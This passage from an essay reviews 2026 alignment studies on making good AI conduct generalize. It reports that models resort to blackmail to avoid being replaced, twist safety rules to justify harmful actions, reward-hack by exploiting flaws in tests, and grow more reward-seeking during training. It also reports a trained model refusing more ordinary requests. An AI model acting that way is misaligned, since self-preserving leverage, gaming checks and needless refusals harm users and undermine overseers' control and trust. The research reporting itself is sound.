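Every transcript in the first set showed an AI resisting a temptation much like those in the tests, yet training on them removed less than a third of the misaligned choices. Adding the reasoning removed most of them. This comparison does not isolate the effect of giving reasons, because the best set of added instructions also told the AI to be open, to oppose deception and to leave final decisions to humans. The transcripts may therefore have taught those values more clearly as well as explaining them. The researchers also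 chose this set from several by its results, which may make the 3% look slightly better than it should.

The advice conversations in the last row look quite different from the tests. In them, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and the model explains what it thinks the user should do. The user faces the dilemma, and the model has no tools and nothing to lose. Training on these conversations worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that more closely resembled the tests. The model trained on them also did best overall on a broader assessment of misaligned behaviour, whereas the first kind of training, on safe actions alone, had not improved results in wider checks.

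But the advice was evidently effective because of the content of the answers, not because the situations were unfamiliar. Before training, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this step, the rate of misaligned choices was 19%, hardly better than with no additional training. When they instead left out a step that improved the users' questions, the rate was 2%, suggesting that the polish of the questions mattered far less.

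The researchers also tested variety more directly by taking chats in which a user makes a harmful request and adding tool descriptions and more varied background instructions, leaving the request unchanged. Although the tools were never useful, reinforcement learning reduced misaligned choices somewhat faster when the training included these chats. The added material worked a little like the irrelevant stripe widths that helped people transfer what they had learned in a visual task, because it kept good conduct from being tied to plain conversation.

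In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. Although the stories were not about blackmail, a large enough set of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Improvements from this kind of training also lasted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers do not fully understand why these methods work, and they ran most of the experiments on small and mid-sized models.

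### Stating the principle before giving examples

In the CoinRun levels, the examples fitted two goals equally well, and the researchers could separate the goals by moving some of the coins. Researchers can also tell the learner which goal the examples illustrate. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) did this with language models in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They first trained models on documents that discuss a model specification, which, like a constitution, describes how a model should behave, and then on examples of the behaviour.

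In Li and colleagues' simplest experiment, the examples expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they like affordable things, because they like American things, or for no wider reason. Li and colleagues wrote two specifications, one explaining the preferences by affordability and the other by a liking for American culture. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B (2024) on documents about each specification, then trained both copies on the same cheese examples.

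The first model then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Both were trained on the same cheese examples, so the difference must have come from the documents. The examples also contributed, since models trained on the documents but not the examples showed the values less strongly.

Li and colleagues then tried the method on agentic misalignment. Their specification explained, among other things, why fear of being replaced can distort judgement and why an AI with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. The examples were short conversations with no tools or tempting emails.

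| Misaligned choices | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3 32B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Specification first, then examples | 5% | 7% |

The specification also reduced the number of examples needed by a factor of 10 to 60, depending on the model and on whether the examples included written reasoning. With enough examples that included reasoning, though, Qwen3 came close to zero even without the specification, and the test was then too easy to show any remaining difference.

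Another experiment compared explaining rules with adding more detailed ones. All versions of the specification had the same five core rules. One version only stated them, another also explained the values behind them, and a third, as long as the second, added many smaller rules instead. Both the explanations and the smaller rules reduced misaligned choices.

The clearest difference between the three approaches was how often a model twisted its own safety rules to justify a harmful action. Qwen2.5 did this 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% with the smaller rules and 2% with the explanations. For Qwen3 the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. Explanations therefore seem to help a model interpret a rule as its writers meant it, but the experiment gives no reason to think that detailed rules are useless.

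### Rewarding beneficial traits

Anthropic's researchers mostly trained models to imitate good answers. At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues used rewards instead in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They had a model generate realistic conversations that tested 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in 12 fields including health, law and engineering. In one conversation, a director wants the status lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter for a visit in 50 minutes, and a good answer avoids updating the whole fleet at once.

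These conversations made up 5% of one model's reinforcement learning. A comparison model had the same amount of training without them. The first model did better on 44 of 53 tests that were not part of its training, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically reliable.

In a stricter experiment, all the special conversations were about health, but the model still did better on 17 of 19 tests about other subjects. One test used programming tasks that a model could pass only by exploiting a flaw in the checks, a behaviour called reward hacking. The health-trained model scored 0.400 for avoiding reward hacking, compared with 0.136 for the comparison model.

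That result complicates the case for variety, because training in one field was enough to change behaviour in many. Jagadeesh and colleagues did not compare one field with 12 on the same tests, so we can't tell how much the extra fields added. The health conversations may also have varied in more important ways, such as the kinds of pressure users put on the model.

Another control shows that varied situations were not enough by themselves. The researchers kept the full set of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions, instead of the beneficial traits that the developers wanted the answers to have in common. The resulting model did not reliably improve on any of ten representative tests, while the model rewarded for those traits improved on seven.

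The model was more cautious than the comparison model, which may explain some of the gain. It refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2%, and 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 1.5%. Refusals cannot explain all of the gain, because the model did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only questions that both models had answered.

A model might also learn to recognise tests and behave well only during them. Sixteen of the 53 tests used material from real use of OpenAI's products, and the model did better on 14 of these. The average gain in this group was only 3.6 percentage points. Artificial tests may exaggerate the benefit, but the two groups also covered different behaviour.

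In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the study with open models and their own data because OpenAI did not publish its training conversations. They reproduced the main results with GPT-OSS-20B but found much weaker effects in two newer models. They suspect that their synthetic data was not good enough to improve those models, which also had less room to improve.

### What else the examples share

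Reinforcement learning can strengthen a trait that nobody meant to reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation gives the change in the average of a trait z from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

In biology, w is the number of offspring an individual has. In training, we can think of it as the factor by which an update increases the weight of a response. The covariance Cov(w, z) is positive if responses with more of the trait tend to have a higher w, and w̄ is the average of w.

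In a made-up set of ten responses, five are right and five are wrong. Four of the right ones and one of the wrong ones mention what the grader wants, so 50% have this trait. If an update doubles the weight of every right answer, responses with the trait have a weight of 4 × 2 + 1 = 9, out of a total of 5 × 2 + 5 = 15. The trait's share rises to 60%, although the reward depended only on whether the answer was right. The equation gives the same change, 0.15 ÷ 1.5 = 0.1.

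*Trait Hitchhiking* tests this in a small artificial system whose reward depends only on the quality of an action. Training increased a separate trait when it correlated positively with quality and decreased it when the correlation was negative. Training could not change the trait if no action showed it to begin with.

In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues, from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, developed a mathematical framework for how training favours some traits over others. They predict that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, which means working out what will score well and doing that, whether or not the developers intended it.

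A rough calculation of our own shows why training in varied environments can favour general strategies. Suppose there are 1,000 training steps. In a single environment, a habit suited to that environment and a general strategy each have 1,000 chances to earn a reward, so if the habit is more common at the start, it will probably stay ahead. If the steps are split evenly across 100 environments, each local habit has only ten chances, while the general strategy still has 1,000.

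An earlier mathematical model, *Physics of RL*, leads to the same prediction. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more diverse the training must be for it to prevail, but in this model it can prevail even if it starts out very rare, given enough diversity.

The same reasoning applies to useful general strategies, such as checking one's work or reading the instructions carefully. Variety doesn't distinguish between these and reward-seeking if all of them earn rewards everywhere. In CoinRun, varying the coin's position was enough because the reward followed the coin. To separate reward-seeking from the intended strategy, developers would need cases where seeking reward and doing the job properly lead to different answers, and a grader that rewards the right one.

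Evidence on whether reward-seeking grows during training is mixed. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI reported an experiment on versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one behaviour while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to choose the behaviour the grader rewarded. The pseudonymous researcher vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Neither experiment varied the diversity of the training, so neither tests the prediction about variety.

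Training examples can also share something that nobody can see in them. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied unwanted behaviour in a version of Google's Gemini that had learned by imitating another model's answers. Removing examples with visible faults often did little to reduce the behaviour. For some small sets of prompts, removing the prompts did not stop the model from resorting to blackmail in the email test, but having a different model answer them did. The behaviour apparently came from the model that wrote the original answers, although Engels and Nanda could not identify which features of those answers transmitted it.

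### Whether the models form a schema

Some of these results resemble the human ones. Training on a specification followed by examples worked better than training on either alone, much as people learned a statistical rule best from an abstract statement together with examples. The studies measured behaviour, so they don't establish that the models had formed a schema, such as "an attractive goal, a forbidden short cut, and reasons not to take it". Other changes inside a model could produce the same behaviour.

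The models may simply have become more cautious in a wider range of situations. That would resemble Gorman and Goldstone's account of varied throwing practice, which does not involve a schema. The increase in refusals in OpenAI's study fits this explanation, but answers that were not refusals also improved, which suggests that caution is only part of it.

Another explanation is that training changed the character the model plays. Language models learn to write as many different people and fictional AIs, and later training encourages them to write as one helpful assistant. Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that rewarding good conduct may strengthen this character as a whole. That could explain why training on health conversations reduced cheating in programming, even though the two activities have little relational structure in common.

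Anthropic's results also suggest that a model's character affects how it generalises. In the research-sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 made more misaligned choices when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The name is a surface feature, so a schema for the dilemma should not depend on it. Even after Kutasov and colleagues trained models on the constitution, the models gave different answers about Claude's beliefs and their own.

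The models' earlier training data also included a great deal of writing about ethics, and three million tokens of advice were a tiny addition to that data as a whole. The advice may therefore have taught the models when to use ethical reasoning that they could already produce. In people, this would be closer to improving retrieval than to forming a new schema. Fong, Krantz and Nisbett explained the success of statistical training in people in a similar way.

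Researchers could separate some of these explanations by varying surface and structure independently, as Gentner and colleagues did with the hawk stories. For example, an email agent might again discover damaging information about the executive who plans to replace it, but this time the information is evidence of fraud that the agent has a clear duty to report. A model that had learned why blackmail is wrong should report the fraud without using the evidence to bargain for its survival. A model that had only become more cautious might say nothing. If a model reported the fraud under the name Claude but tried to bargain under another name, that would suggest its good conduct was tied to the Claude character.

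### Small tasks and learning at scale

Much of the evidence on variety comes from small tasks, such as predicting numbers or running towards a coin. Lampinen argues that small tasks can mislead researchers about learning at scale, because larger and richer experience changes what a system learns and how it generalises. He cites work led by Felix Hill in which agents learned to follow instructions that combined familiar words in new ways. With the same split between training and test instructions, agents that learned in an interactive 3D world got every new combination right, while those that learned from still images did much worse. A researcher who had used only the images would have underestimated what such networks can learn.

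Lampinen also thinks that the best solution to one narrow task may differ from the one used by a system that handles many tasks. A researcher who believes that the mind works by logic may design a logic puzzle, build a program that solves it and treat its success as support for the theory. Lampinen borrows the phrase "setting your own homework" for this, and admits he has done it himself. He recommends separating the design of the test from the design of the model, and using realistic material in which researchers still control the features that matter to the theory.

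A reader who studies human vision objected in a comment on the essay that people in laboratory experiments have already had a lifetime of varied experience, so a small, controlled task can reveal which solution their brains have reached. If changing one feature of a picture affects people and a network differently, they probably recognise objects in different ways, even if both do well on ordinary photographs. The reader added that many networks learn from far more data than people do, so matching human performance does not make them good models of human learning.

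The two arguments are partly about different things. Lampinen's is strongest against experiments in which a system does all its learning on a small task, as the networks of Raventós and colleagues did. The figure of 16,000 tasks comes from that set-up, so it doesn't indicate how many dilemmas safety training would need. The reader's argument is about small tests of systems that have already learned from a great deal of experience, such as the radiation problem for students and the email scenario for Claude. A small test can show that two systems differ, but a match on one test is weaker evidence that they work alike, because different methods can give the same answer. For example, the CoinRun agents would have passed any test that left the coin at the end of the level.
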